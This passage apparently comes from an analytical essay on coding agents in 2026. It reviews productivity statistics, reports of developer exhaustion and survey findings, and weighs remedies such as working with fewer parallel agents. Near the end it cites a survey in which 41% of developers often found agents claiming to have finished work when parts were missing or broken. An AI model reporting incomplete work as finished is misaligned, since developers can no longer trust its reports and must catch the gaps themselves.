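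DX (2026), another company that sells measurement software, also found only a modest rise in pull requests, of 10% to 15% between November 2024 and February 2026. Two vendors with different customers thus put the increase in the low to middle teens. Programmers who feel twice as fast may really be typing code twice as fast and still merge only a few more changes a month.

### Where the 441.5% came from

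The figure most often repeated from all this is that AI has increased review time by 441.5%. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review*, for example, lists it among measurements made "at scale". It comes from Faros' March 2026 analysis and means that the median time a pull request spent in review was about 5.4 times as long in a team's high-AI quarters as in its low-AI quarters.

The 5.4-times figure measures how long changes stayed in the review stage, not how long people spent reading code. Faros took it from work-tracking systems such as Jira, which record when a task enters and leaves each stage. A change left in review over a weekend therefore adds two days of review time even if nobody looks at it. The average rose less than the median, to about three times its earlier level. Pull requests merged with no review rose by 31%. If those were the simplest ones, the changes still being reviewed would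 be harder on average, which would raise the median even if reviewers worked exactly as before.

The method can't isolate the effect of AI either. Faros compared each team with its own past, and over the two years in which AI use grew, companies also reorganised, changed staff and took on different work. Faros reported only statistically significant relationships, and a measure could be based on data from as few as six companies. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. The monthly number of incidents, meaning failures in running software, was 58% higher in the high-AI quarters than in the low-AI ones, while incidents per pull request rose by 243%. For both to be true of the same teams, the number of pull requests must have fallen by more than half, but developers were merging more of them, so the two figures probably describe different groups of teams. The bug figures are consistent with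 the rise in pull requests.

Faros also gains if managers believe there is a hidden problem that only measurement reveals. Faros argues in its report that surveys of how developers feel are unreliable, that companies need records from their own systems, and that Faros can help them look further. This commercial interest doesn't make the numbers false.

Faros' 2025 report found a 9% increase in the defect rate per developer, and its 2026 report, which used a different set of companies, found a 54% increase. Osmani treats these increases as the rates themselves, writing that the defect rate per developer went "from 9% to 54%".

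The general direction is probably still right. LinearB's *AI in software development*, from another measurement vendor, reports that pull requests from AI agents wait 17.6 hours for a review, against 3.4 hours for unassisted work, but that the review goes faster once it starts. Only 33% of AI pull requests are merged within 30 days, compared with 84% of the others. These figures suggest that much of the delay is waiting, which slows the company down but doesn't tire the reviewer, although knowing about a long queue may still be a burden.

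### Better models and merged changes

An American export directive inadvertently allowed a cleaner test when it cut off access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after the model's release. Access returned on 1 July, less than a week before Holz posted. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

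The share of pull requests merged within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who moved to a new model in one of six other upgrades merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more.

The title claims more than this evidence can support. Before the upgrades, those developers already merged about 94.5% of their pull requests within a week, so there was little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 changes from the Fable 5 comparison, developers merged their own work 95% of the time, and they would probably approve it with either model. The weekly count is more informative, and it makes a large jump in the number of changes unlikely. But it counts a one-line fix the same as a whole new feature, so it could miss a better model's help with harder jobs. That is how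 METR could find a 1.8-fold gain on one fixed task while Hua found almost none.

### Speed and value

Nielsen (2026), in *Ten takeaways from the AI Engineering Report 2026*, objects that Faros calls its gains "business value" without showing whether they make customers better off. The same objection applies to most of this evidence. Faros reports a 66% increase in large features finished, for example, but that doesn't show whether users wanted those features.

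Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and founders, about how AI had changed the speed and value of their work. Their median estimates were that they did tasks three times as fast with AI, but that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question's wording. One likely reason for the gap is that people take on tasks because AI makes them quick. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, even though the dashboard hardly matters.

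Even the lower numbers may be too high. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and most participants were paid. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The researchers looked closely at seven people who had claimed gains of tenfold or more. They could inspect public work from two of them, and were confident that both had overstated their gains.

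*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review, finds the same pattern in the wider literature. Positive results are most common where researchers asked people how productive they felt, while objective measures give many more neutral and negative results. Employers often can't check whether their programmers are faster. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 practitioners and found that most of the practitioners' organisations had no objective measures of productivity or quality.

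Holz's friends were therefore probably getting more done than they would have without AI. Keen users could plausibly do 1.4 to 2 times as much useful work with it, though nobody has measured this well. It is much less likely that his friends were *extremely* productive.

### Feeling productive and tired

Starting many things at once could make programmers feel both productive and tired, even if half of their changes led nowhere. Each new change gives them something to show for the day, but switching between changes takes some attention. In Faros' data, developers in high-AI quarters worked on 67% more pull requests a day, and 26% more of their open tasks had gone a week without activity.

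Checking code can have a similar effect. Baolin and Harvey's *Balancing AI tensions* reports that more than 80% of the technology professionals in DORA's 2025 survey believed AI had raised their productivity. From separate interviews with engineers, it concludes that the time saved writing code often goes into auditing and verifying it. The time saved is easier to notice than the time spent checking, because the code appears within minutes while the checking is spread through the day and partly done by colleagues.

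Suppose a programmer used to merge eight changes a week and now merges twelve, and she ends the week exhausted but pleased with the result. She may have done 50% more work in the same hours, and supervising agents may be tiring. Or she may have worked longer hours. Four of the changes may be tools she wouldn't have bothered to build by hand. Or the changes may need so many repairs the following month that she has gained nothing.

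To tell these apart, she would have to write down on Monday what she most needed to finish, record her hours, and count later repairs against the original task, including those by colleagues. If she finishes the important work sooner while working the same hours, and it doesn't have to be redone, the productivity is real. If she is still more tired than before, longer hours can't be the reason.

A proper experiment would also need to record tiredness, which few have done. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) notes that research connecting productivity gains with developers' well-being is scarce. METR's experience suggests that keen users would refuse to work without AI on half their days, but they might agree to use one agent on some days and four on others. If the tasks were similar and the hours the same, comparing those days would show whether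 the extra agents produced more useful work, more exhaustion or both.

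## February to June 2026: the first accounts and studies of exhaustion

Programmers were writing about exhaustion from coding agents well before Holz asked about it. *AI Is Frying Developers' Brains. Here Are Some Ways to Fix It* (Rumage, 2026) reports that Steve Yegge had described agents as addictive in June 2025. The best-known essays appeared between January and April 2026, and Harvard Business Review published two studies in February and March. The essayists describe the exhaustion in detail, but they are heavy users and several read one another's work. The studies also covered ordinary employees, though neither could establish that AI made them tired.

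### Late nights, short tasks and other people's code

In January the open-source developer Armin Ronacher (2026) wrote in *Agent Psychosis* that many programmers had caught an "agent coding addiction". When he first got hooked on Claude, he didn't sleep, and he spent two months prompting it excessively and building many tools that he then hardly used. He felt very productive at the time, and he thinks people who mix only with other enthusiasts can keep feeling that way because nobody checks what they have made. When someone running a tenth parallel session at three in the morning tells him they have never been more productive, he sees a person who might need to step away from the machine. But he also calls agents a huge productivity boost.

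In *AI fatigue is real and nobody talks about it*, Siddhant Khare, who builds infrastructure for AI agents, complains about the working day itself rather than lost sleep, which would tire anyone. Before AI, he might spend a full day on one problem. Now he might touch six, because each "only takes an hour with AI", as Futurism quotes him. Six one-hour problems add up to an ordinary day, so he is blaming the switching between problems rather than the hours. He thinks AI has reduced the work of producing code but increased the work of coordination, review and decision-making, all of which people have to do.

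Summers (2026), in *The Human-in-the-Loop is Tired*, writes about what she calls the fatigue of supervision. She is a designer and programmer at Pydantic, which makes tools for building and monitoring AI software. She describes spending nearly two full days on a plan for a model to carry out, then watching the model work from the wrong plan or invent components that didn't exist. She finds it tiring to keep the purpose of a change in mind while reading a large amount of mostly correct output. She also thinks that writing code by hand offered many small rewards, such as working out a difficult piece of logic, and that agents now do much of the work that provided them. This second complaint, like Brockman's, is more about enjoyment than tiredness.

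Her colleague Douwe, who maintains Pydantic's framework for building agents, woke up each morning to about thirty pull requests that other people's AI tools had produced overnight, and he had to judge each one quickly. Ronacher, who also maintains open-source projects, says such a pull request can take a minute to generate and an hour to review. Maintainers can therefore be exhausted by agents without running any themselves, and limiting their own use wouldn't help.

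In *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, Willison (2026) recounts that by April he was running four agents on four problems and was "wiped out for the day" by about 11 a.m. He also said that interruptions disrupted his work much less than they used to, because he only needs two minutes occasionally to tell an agent what to do next. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that switching alone explains the exhaustion. Perhaps it is easy to return to one agent, whose conversation shows where the task stood, but hard to think about four problems in a morning. Willison also said that using agents well draws on all of his 25 years of experience, so difficult decisions may be tiring him more than the number of switches.

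Some accounts were more extreme. Axios reported that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was spending 16 hours a day giving commands to agents and felt "extremely nervous" when he had tokens (his subscription's allowance of AI use) left near the end of the month. Quentin Rousseau, who co-founded the software company Rootly, couldn't sleep for months after he switched to agents and eventually needed medication. The software engineer Tom Dale wrote in February that nearly every engineer he had talked to was having some degree of mental health crisis (reposted in Willison, 2026). Dale saw compulsive use of agents and what he called near-manic episodes among people he knew, but he gave no numbers.

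These reports are not fully independent. Willison discussed both Yegge's essay and the first of the two Harvard Business Review studies on his blog, and Summers then cited Willison's post about the study and recognised herself in it. Their agreement still has some value as evidence, particularly since Khare and Summers work on AI tools and had no obvious commercial reason to call them exhausting. It shows that the experience was real and familiar among keen users, but not how common it was among programmers.

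### Exhaustion before AI

Programmers worked through the night long before they had agents. Axios mentions all-nighters before deadlines, and a commentary from the technology publisher O'Reilly mentions staying up until four in the morning over a stubborn bug or an interesting idea. Mental fatigue was already common in the earlier survey that Starr and Storey cite. The people who took up agents most eagerly may be people who would otherwise have lost sleep over another project.

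AI may have changed how often programmers stay up working. A programmer can go to bed after fixing a bug, but with an agent they can always assign another task. Willison had met people who stayed up an extra half hour to set their agents going and then woke at four. O'Reilly's commentator fears that AI will make the occasional heroic night a way of life. That is plausible, but none of these writers compared how often they had stayed up before and after they adopted agents.

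The excitement may also wear off. Ronacher's binge lasted two months. Some of Willison's friends worked through ten or fifteen years of unfinished side projects in a couple of months, then felt a sense of loss because they had nothing left to build. If novelty keeps people awake, their exhaustion should ease as they get used to agents, but not if the work itself is tiring.

### Yegge's argument for a shorter day

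Most of these writers describe a feeling, but Yegge (2026) makes an argument about pay and working hours. In *The AI Vampire*, published in February, he compares AI to Colin Robinson, a character in the television comedy *What We Do in the Shadows* who feeds on other people's energy.

He imagines a worker who is the only person at her company using AI and has become ten times as productive. In Scenario A, she still works eight hours a day. Her employer gets ten days' work for one day's pay, because her salary doesn't rise to match. She ends up exhausted, and her colleagues resent her. In Scenario B, she works for one hour, produces about as much as she used to, and keeps the whole gain as free time. If everyone did this, the company would go out of business within a year.

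Yegge concludes that workers and employers have to split the gain. He uses dollars per hour as his measure, and says that individual employees have little power over the dollars but together have a lot of power over the hours. The new working day is three to four hours, according to AI-written notes on his site.

Both scenarios depend on the factor of ten. Keen users could plausibly do 1.4 to 2 times as much useful work with AI (see the previous section). Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, mentions a February 2025 estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that workers were 33% more productive in each hour they used generative AI. That is far below a tenfold gain, though the estimate covers many occupations and older tools.

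The O'Reilly commentary suggests one reason why overall gains are smaller. Most developers, it estimates, spend at most 20% of their time writing code. If agents make that fifth of the job ten times as fast and leave the rest alone, the work takes 82% of the time it used to:

0.80 + (0.20 / 10) = 0.82

That makes a programmer about 1.22 times as productive overall. Agents also help with testing and finding bugs, so they probably speed up more than a fifth of the job. But even if they did their part instantly, they would have to do 90% of the job to make a programmer ten times as productive.

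The proposed four-hour day looks very different at these rates:

| Useful output per hour, compared with before AI | Time needed to match the old eight-hour day | Output of a four-hour day, compared with the old day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 48 minutes | 5 times as much |
| 2 times | 4 hours | The same |
| 1.4 times | 5 hours 43 minutes | 30% less |
| 1.22 times | 6 hours 34 minutes | 39% less |

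If productivity rose tenfold, an employer could halve everyone's hours at full pay and still get five times the output. If productivity only doubled, halving hours would leave output unchanged, so the workers would get all of the gain. With any smaller increase, the employer would be paying the same for less output.

Yegge's claim about who receives the gain is more convincing, at least in the short run. A salaried programmer who doubles her output in March will not usually earn twice as much in April, though she may later get a promotion or a better job elsewhere. Once rival companies have the same tools, competition may pass much of the gain to customers through lower prices, leaving less for the company and its programmers to divide.

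But an unfair division can't explain all the exhaustion. Ronacher was building tools for himself. Rousseau co-founded his company, and he told Axios that founders are "by default" more addicted to these tools. Nobody was taking the value of their extra hours, but both men still lost sleep. If Holz's friends are mostly founders, they can also work less without anyone's permission.

Yegge has a separate reason for slowing down. He says AI has turned everyone into Jeff Bezos by automating the easy work and leaving only difficult decisions and problem-solving. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *The AI Vampire*, quotes Yegge as saying he is comfortable at that pace only for bursts of a few hours, once or occasionally twice a day. Willison takes four hours of agent work as the realistic limit, while O'Reilly's commentator gives Yegge's advice as four or five. Willison had said in February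 that he was spent after an hour or two. These limits all come from personal experience and may not apply to other programmers.

This second reason holds even if the gain is less than tenfold. If a programmer's judgement gets worse after four hours with agents, a fifth hour may produce code that somebody has to repair. O'Reilly's commentator describes being tempted, when tired, to accept a change because it works and passes its tests, without thinking about how it fits the overall plan. That is a good argument for limiting the hours spent supervising agents, but not for a four-hour working day, because the programmer could spend the afternoon on other work.

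### Eight months inside one company

The first study in Harvard Business Review suggests that workers can end up in Yegge's Scenario A without pressure from their employer. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye, of UC Berkeley's business school, studied an American technology company with 200 employees. The research ran from April to December 2025, according to Willison's (2026) *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*.

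Ye told Laura Counts, in an interview for the university, that she regularly spent time on site, sitting in on meetings and watching how people moved between tasks. She also conducted more than 40 interviews, asking people what they now attempted that they wouldn't have tried before AI and how they felt at the end of the day. *In the workforce, AI is having the opposite effect it was supposed to* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the interviewees worked in engineering, product, design, research and operations.

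Ye and Ranganathan found that work had intensified in three ways. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done, or that nobody would have attempted. They also worked during gaps in the day, sending prompts over lunch, before meetings or in the evening. And they worked on more tasks at once, sometimes with several agents running.

The company hadn't forced anyone to use AI. Employees did more because they found it exciting to be able to. Over time, Ye says, the extra effort can come to be expected, which pushes people to expand their work again. Colleagues unintentionally added to the pressure because they could see each other producing more. One worker had expected to save time and work less, but told the researchers that "you just work the same amount or even more."

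Ye was most surprised by a contrast very close to Holz's sentence. People described momentum and greater ability when they talked about individual moments of prompting and experimenting, but some described feeling busier, more stretched or less able to disconnect when they looked back on their work as a whole. If Holz's friends are similar, they could truthfully report feeling productive during the session and drained when they thought about the week.

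Ye saw some of the work herself, so her observations are stronger evidence of how people's habits changed than a questionnaire would be. But she and Ranganathan didn't report how much longer people worked or how much more tired they became. The study covered one company without a comparison group, and they described it as research in progress. Much of it took place before the autumn 2025 models made agents part of many programmers' daily routine.

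Some of the press coverage treated the researchers' warnings as results. Rogelberg writes that the larger workload led to more burnout and made the workplace less efficient in the long run, but Ye told Counts that constant switching and reduced recovery *can* impair judgement and increase errors over time. The study covered eight months at one company, which was long enough to notice people skipping breaks but too short to establish what happens to them over several years.

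### The "AI brain fry" survey

In the second study, *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers at large companies. Most of the researchers work for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, and others are from the University of California, Riverside.

Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of AI users said they had felt mentally fatigued from using or overseeing AI tools more than their minds could handle, which the researchers call brain fry. Some described a buzzing feeling, headaches or a mental fog. A finance director who had been going back and forth with AI could no longer tell whether the result made sense, and had to leave it until the next day.

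HCAMag's *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees* lists the rates for twelve kinds of job. Marketing had the highest, at 25.9%, followed by human resources at 19.3% and operations at 17.9%. Engineering and software development came fourth at 17.8%, and IT was at 16.0%. Product managers and company leaders were both at 8.6%, and legal staff had the lowest rate, 5.6%.

The survey is therefore no evidence that programming is an especially exhausting way to use AI. But the groups must have been small. If the 1,488 people were spread evenly across the twelve jobs, each would have 124, and the figure for software could be about seven percentage points too high or too low by chance. So software's position in the ranking means little, although its rate is clearly far below Dale's "nearly every" engineer. Many of the developers in the survey probably used AI much less than his acquaintances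 did.

Bedard and colleagues also compared workers who used AI in different ways or under different managers:

| Workers compared | Reported difference |
|---|---|
| Those whose AI tools needed a lot of oversight, against those whose tools needed less | 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue, 19% more information overload |
| Those who reported brain fry, against AI users who didn't | 33% more decision fatigue, 11% more minor errors, 39% more major errors |
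| The same two groups | 34% against 25% actively intending to leave their job |
| Those whose managers answered their questions about AI | 15% lower mental fatigue scores |
| Those whose managers left them to work AI out alone | 5% higher mental fatigue scores |
| Those who used AI to replace tedious tasks | 15% lower burnout scores, but no similar fall in mental fatigue |

The most taxing kind of use was oversight, meaning how much people had to monitor, check and correct the tools. This fits what Summers and Khare describe. The difference in fatigue is modest. On a scale from one to five, for example, a 12% rise would take an average score from 2.5 to 2.8. That seems too small to match Willison's lost afternoons, though an average can hide a few people who are much worse off.

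Workers in the study who handed tedious tasks to AI were less burned out, perhaps because they enjoyed their work more, but they weren't less mentally tired. Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, one of the researchers, told Rumage that nobody had yet shown that repeated brain fry leads to burnout.

People also reported more fatigue if their team pressured them to use AI or if they thought their employer would expect more work because of it. Those who felt their employer valued work-life balance reported less strain, even when they used AI extensively. BCG concludes that how people and organisations shape the use of AI matters more than how much each person uses it.

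The survey can't establish that, because workers answered it only once. Heavy checking may make workers tired, but tired workers may also check more because they trust themselves less. Employees who already want to leave may be more willing to complain about their tools, and a supportive manager probably reduces fatigue for reasons unrelated to AI. Workers reported how often they made errors, so those who felt foggy may simply have remembered more of them.

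The main question has its own problem, because people could say yes only if they had decided that AI was responsible for their tiredness. Because it uses the word "ever", it also counts someone who had one bad afternoon the same as someone who feels this way every week.

BCG advises companies on how to introduce AI, and its researchers recommend redesigning jobs, training staff and monitoring their cognitive load. The firm can sell help with a harm that better management would fix, so reporting that AI harms workers isn't necessarily against its interests. Kellerman told Rumage that engineering leaders whose teams report brain fry have "months — not years" to change how they operate. That deadline can't have come from the survey, which didn't follow anyone over time.

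### Three tools or three agents

Programmers may find the limit of three AI tools the most useful finding. Search Engine Journal reports that workers' perceived productivity rose from one AI tool to two, rose more slowly with a third, and dipped after that. Rogelberg says it "plummeted" at four or more.

Others report the same result as a limit on the number of agents. Rumage writes that productivity starts to decline when workers take on a fourth agent, and HCAMag quotes the researchers warning of adverse effects "after the use of three AI agents at the same time". For a programmer, counting agents is very different from counting tools. Someone who uses a chatbot, an image generator, a meeting summariser and a coding assistant has four tools but may never run two at once, while Willison's four agents could all be copies of one tool.

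If the survey question was about tools, the results don't give a safe number of parallel agents. Even if it was about agents, the limit of three would be an average across marketing, finance and other jobs, whose tasks vary greatly in how long they run and how long they take to check. Depending on those times, the calculation in an earlier section put the most agents a programmer could keep busy at about two to five. The survey also relied on how productive people felt, which METR's trial showed can be badly wrong. And people may turn to a fourth tool because the first three aren't working well. If so, dropping one wouldn't make them more productive.

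The survey suggests that more AI doesn't always make people feel more productive. In March, Bedard told Rogelberg that people were getting a lot more done but felt they were reaching the limits of their brain power, with too many decisions to make. Holz wrote much the same about his friends four months later.

### Checking code and choosing between versions

Khare, Summers and the BCG researchers all grouped checking and deciding together. In June, Gəruslu (2026) tried to separate them in *Human Oversight and Overload*. He is a professor of software engineering at Queen's University Belfast and also publishes as Vahid Garousi.

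He defines the *oversight burden* as the total effort of reviewing, validating, repairing and integrating what AI produces. *Cognitive overload* is the mental strain of evaluating, filtering and refining its suggestions. Suppose an engineer asks for code that rejects invalid entries in a form, and the AI returns several versions with optional settings and extra functions. Testing whether a version rejects an impossible date is part of the oversight burden. The strain of deciding which version suits the rest of the project is part of cognitive overload, and the engineer would still have to make that choice if every version were correct.

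More reliable models should therefore reduce the oversight burden, but they may not reduce overload much if they also produce more good options. To reduce oversight, Gəruslu suggests asking for small, well-defined pieces of code, setting aside fixed times for review, and having senior engineers check anything that affects security. One test of one payment function, for example, is easier to verify than a complete shopping-cart system. For overload, he suggests limiting how many times an engineer re-prompts before fixing the code by hand, reviewing code in a separate session from generating it, and alternating AI-heavy work with other tasks.

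The evidence behind the distinction is thin. Gəruslu based it on eight sources from the summer of 2025, seven of them blog posts and similar pieces by practitioners. Seven of the eight discuss oversight, but only two discuss overload. The one academic study is about frustration and creative output. His graph of how hidden burdens reduce productivity is an illustration, not based on measurements. He also says similar concerns appear in Khare's essay, Business Insider and Harvard Business Review, but Business Insider had interviewed Khare, and the words Gəruslu quotes from Khare closely match the Berkeley researchers' own warning.

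His examples also come mostly from assistants and chat tools, which offer the programmer one suggestion after another. An agent usually chooses a version itself, so its user may have fewer options to compare. But someone with several agents still has a lot to take in, because each returns a finished change. The two burdens probably overlap. In the BCG survey, the workers who had to do the most oversight reported 19% more information overload.

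In *At What Cost?*, Guizani, Subasinghage and colleagues (2026) note that few studies had examined burnout, stress or work-life balance in AI-assisted programming. They warn that managers who assume AI makes coding quick may expect more features from fewer people and overlook the work of checking the code. They propose measuring stress and burnout with established survey scales, and cognitive load with a standard workload questionnaire or by how often developers switch context. They wrote the paper for a software engineering conference in Montreal that opened on 5 July 2026, probably the day before Holz published his post.

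## July 2026: the answers Holz received and the case for each

Holz had asked for strategies, but several people suggested causes of the exhaustion. Shuming Hu thought that working with agents breaks a programmer's flow. Ben South thought rest had come to feel like lost output. The users xjdr and xlr8harder blamed depleted executive function, the mental capacity for planning, keeping a goal in mind and switching between tasks. Aakash Kumar Nain blamed the models' wordiness.

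Three people suggested remedies. Cat Wu of Anthropic recommended working on one demanding task with one agent. Brandon Jacoby recommended time away from the models and thinking on paper. xjdr wanted better tools for handling agents.

Some of the people who answered Holz had a commercial interest. Lenny's Newsletter's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else* describes Cat Wu as head of product for Claude Code, a coding agent that Anthropic sells. Her advice goes against Anthropic's immediate interest because a customer with one agent will usually buy less than a customer with four, though an exhausted customer may stop buying altogether. xjdr was about to launch a product, and Holz had called the problem a possible opportunity.

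### Programmers who find agents less tiring

These replies all accept that something is wrong, as one would expect, since people who felt fine had little reason to answer a request for coping strategies. By contrast, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 programmers who use agents, and most said that agents reduced their workload (83%), cut the mental effort their tasks required (72%) and made coding more enjoyable (72%).

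Half of all respondents agreed that agents reduced their workload but also rated at least five supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The most demanding were understanding and reviewing code they hadn't written (59%), keeping track of changes across files, sessions or agents (58%), and not knowing whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

The two findings are compatible if people do more tasks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each task takes 30% less effort and a programmer does 50% more of them. Her total daily effort rises by 5% (0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05). She could truthfully report both that agents make her tasks easier and that she is worn out.

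### Broken flow

Psychologists use *flow* to mean complete absorption in an activity, with focused energy and enjoyment. *EditFlow* (2026), a paper on tools that recommend code edits, cites a study in which more than half of developers associated productive days with uninterrupted flow and little context switching. It also cites research on how AI assistants interrupt flow with badly timed suggestions and long-winded output, and by making developers move between windows and constantly check the code.

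*The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) gives Hu some support. Its researchers questioned software engineers twice over six months, and both times 84% said the assistants had improved their productivity. At the start, 53% said their flow had improved. Among the engineers who answered both times, the share reporting worse flow, cognitive load or feedback from their tools rose from 14% to 27%, and flow seemed the most vulnerable of the three.

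The correlation between the engineers' flow and their sense of productivity also fell, from 0.49 to 0.20. A participant in *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) describes how that might feel. Writing code used to put this programmer into a "deep, almost meditative state", but this happens much less now that several agents work at once and each needs reviewing or redirecting. The programmer concluded that flow can fall while momentum rises. Holz's friends could likewise feel productive without being absorbed in their work.

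But losing flow better explains why work becomes less enjoyable than why people are exhausted. A programmer can be very tired after four hours in flow. At the start of the six-month study, 66% of engineers said that assistants had improved their cognitive load, which is some evidence against the idea that broken flow makes the work more taxing. Some people also find flow easier with AI. *Two's a Crowd* (2026), a study of developers with ADHD, quotes one who prefers AI to a human partner because it doesn't interrupt with small talk.

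### Rest that feels like lost output

A programmer who codes by hand delays one task by an hour when she takes an hour's walk. If she has four agents that each finish 20 minutes into the walk, all four sit idle for the other 40 minutes, and she seems to lose 2 hours and 40 minutes of agent work. This arithmetic makes South's explanation easy to understand.

It is misleading if she couldn't have checked the extra work anyway. When finished changes are already waiting for review, no useful work is lost while an agent sits idle, because its output would only have made the queue longer.

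The programmer Aaron Stannard felt this pressure for months. In *Escaping the LLM Coding Rat Race*, he recounts that from the start of 2026 he gave up video games and nearly all other leisure, apart from time with his children, because he thought he would fall behind if his agents weren't busy. He got some great results, but he has since decided that the fear is nonsense and suspects that companies selling AI use encourage it.

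Subscriptions can add to the pressure, since an unused monthly allowance looks like waste. That may be why Andrej Karpathy became nervous about leftover tokens. Axios reports that he had gone from writing 80% of his code by hand to writing none, so leaving tokens unused meant getting less code.

There is some evidence beyond individual accounts. Scientific American describes a report on more than 500 developers by Multitudes, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The developers merged 27.2% more pull requests with AI, and the report found signs that they also worked longer hours. That fits South's explanation, but people might also work longer because of a deadline, a demanding manager or enthusiasm.

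### Executive function and wordy output

Supervising several agents clearly uses executive function, because the programmer has to plan each task, remember its purpose and decide which agent to look at next. The word "depleted" is more doubtful, since it implies the kind of mental supply that the willpower replications failed to find. The work could still be tiring without such a supply.

People with ADHD often have difficulty with executive function, but some participants with ADHD in *Two's a Crowd* used several agents at once to keep up their momentum without feeling overwhelmed by the switching. Answering the tools' clarifying questions and reading their summaries of where tasks stood made them put their own thoughts in order. Agents can evidently take over some of the planning and remembering as well as add to it. One participant complained that agents give "no bird's eye view" of whether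 the work is going the right way, and a small group who chose to use these tools can't represent everyone with ADHD.

Nain's complaint about wordiness is easier to quantify. Suppose an agent writes 600 words where 150 would do, and the programmer reads 240 words a minute. Each reply takes her almost two extra minutes to read, and twenty replies a day take about 37. Agents can also write too much code. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41% of respondents often encountered agents that over-engineered their solutions.

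A programmer can ask for shorter replies with almost no loss of output. But a summary can leave out a detail she needs, and 41% also often found agents claiming to have finished when parts were missing or broken. Shortening such a report makes it quicker to read but doesn't correct it. Nobody seems to have tested whether shorter replies make programmers less tired.

### One demanding task with one agent

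Cat Wu's remedy removes most of the switching. While the agent works, the programmer doesn't have to recall the details of another task and can keep thinking about the same problem. When the change arrives, she still remembers why she asked for it. A demanding task also gives her something to think about during the wait, so she is less likely to get bored and start a second agent.

She waits whenever the agent works, so she gets less done as a result. Not everyone at Anthropic works this way; her colleague Boris Cherny manages hundreds of agents.

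The best support comes from Leroy's experiments on attention residue, though they didn't study programmers using agents or measure tiredness. The "brain fry" survey found that people felt less productive when they used more than three AI tools, but that is little evidence for choosing between one agent and four.

A demanding task may also be tiring in itself. The software engineer Addy Osmani thinks two agents working on new architectural problems will exhaust him faster than four doing well-defined, routine conversions. If he is right, a tired programmer might do better with one *easy* task.

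### Finding a personal limit

In *Your parallel Agent limit*, published in April, Osmani (2026) recommends finding out how many agents one can supervise properly. He suggests starting with one fewer than feels right and watching the quality of one's reviews. A programmer has reached her limit for the session if she starts accepting changes with less confidence before the session is over, or if she no longer quite knows what is happening in more than one task.

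Osmani usually limits himself to three or four agents at once. He says he gets more usable code from three agents whose work he reviews well than from six he half supervises, though six look more productive. He blames some of the tiredness on worry about an agent he hasn't checked for twenty minutes, so he now sets an end time before he starts. He would rather give each agent a smaller task than cut the number of agents, because a clear, narrow task needs less of his attention.

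His example is a two-hour session with three agents, each producing work that takes him 30 minutes to review. The reviews take 90 minutes in total. If he does them within the two hours, he has 30 minutes left for writing instructions and answering questions. If he does them afterwards, the session lasts three and a half hours.

In May, *The Orchestration Tax is You* (Osmani, 2026) also recommended letting finished work pile up a little and reviewing it in one sitting, having agents prove routine points with tests or screenshots, and running agents in the background only on isolated tasks. Osmani gives strange bugs and design decisions his undivided attention, sometimes closing every agent. But reviewing in batches leaves an agent that has misunderstood its task uncorrected for longer, and keeps colleagues waiting for the result.

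All of this is one engineer's experience. He also wrote in that post that he had never felt more productive with his tools, or more tired. His methods may have kept him from feeling worse, but he still had the problem Holz described six weeks later.

### The same day with four agents and with one

This example uses illustrative times to show what a programmer gives up by using one agent. Each task needs 10 minutes of instructions, 30 minutes of agent work and 20 minutes of review. When she returns to a task after working on another, she needs 5 minutes to recall it. Her eight-hour day includes an hour of breaks, leaving seven hours for work.

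On the first day she runs four agents. She starts at 9:00 and finishes writing four sets of instructions at 9:40, just as the first agent finishes. She then recalls and reviews each change in turn until 11:20. She never has to wait for an agent, but the second, third and fourth changes sit for 15, 30 and 45 minutes before she gets to them. She can fit three of these rounds into the day.

On the second day she runs one agent and reviews its work at fixed times. She writes instructions for the first ten minutes of each hour, the agent works for the next thirty, and she reviews for the last twenty. While the agent works, she can think about the task or leave her desk.

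| Illustrative seven hours of work | Four parallel agents | One agent, fixed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished | 12 | 7 |
| Switches between tasks | 23 | 6 |
| Writing instructions | 2 h | 1 h 10 min |
| Recalling tasks | 1 h | None |
| Reviewing | 4 h | 2 h 20 min |
| Programmer waiting for an agent | None | 3 h 30 min |
| Finished changes waiting for the programmer | 4 h 30 min in total | None |

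On the second day, with one agent, she finishes 42% fewer tasks. Five of the first day's twelve changes would have to be worthless for the second day to match the first. But she spends only three and a half hours actively working with the agent, instead of seven. If an agent stopped once per task to ask a question, she would face twelve interruptions on the first day, mostly in the middle of another task, and seven on the second, all while she was waiting.

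With two agents, she would finish nine tasks and still spend nearly two hours waiting. Or she could run four agents for two rounds, skip her breaks, and stop at 1:40 p.m. with eight tasks finished, one more than she would finish in a whole day with one agent. The example doesn't show whether a short, crowded day is less tiring than a long day with pauses, and research on switching doesn't settle it either.

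The example also gives every task equal weight. Cat Wu recommended a demanding task, which may be worth more than several small ones and may be impossible to split between agents.

### Time away and short breaks

Jacoby combines time away from the models with thinking on paper, and the two may work differently. Time away is rest, while thinking on paper is still work, though it doesn't involve reading output or switching between agents.

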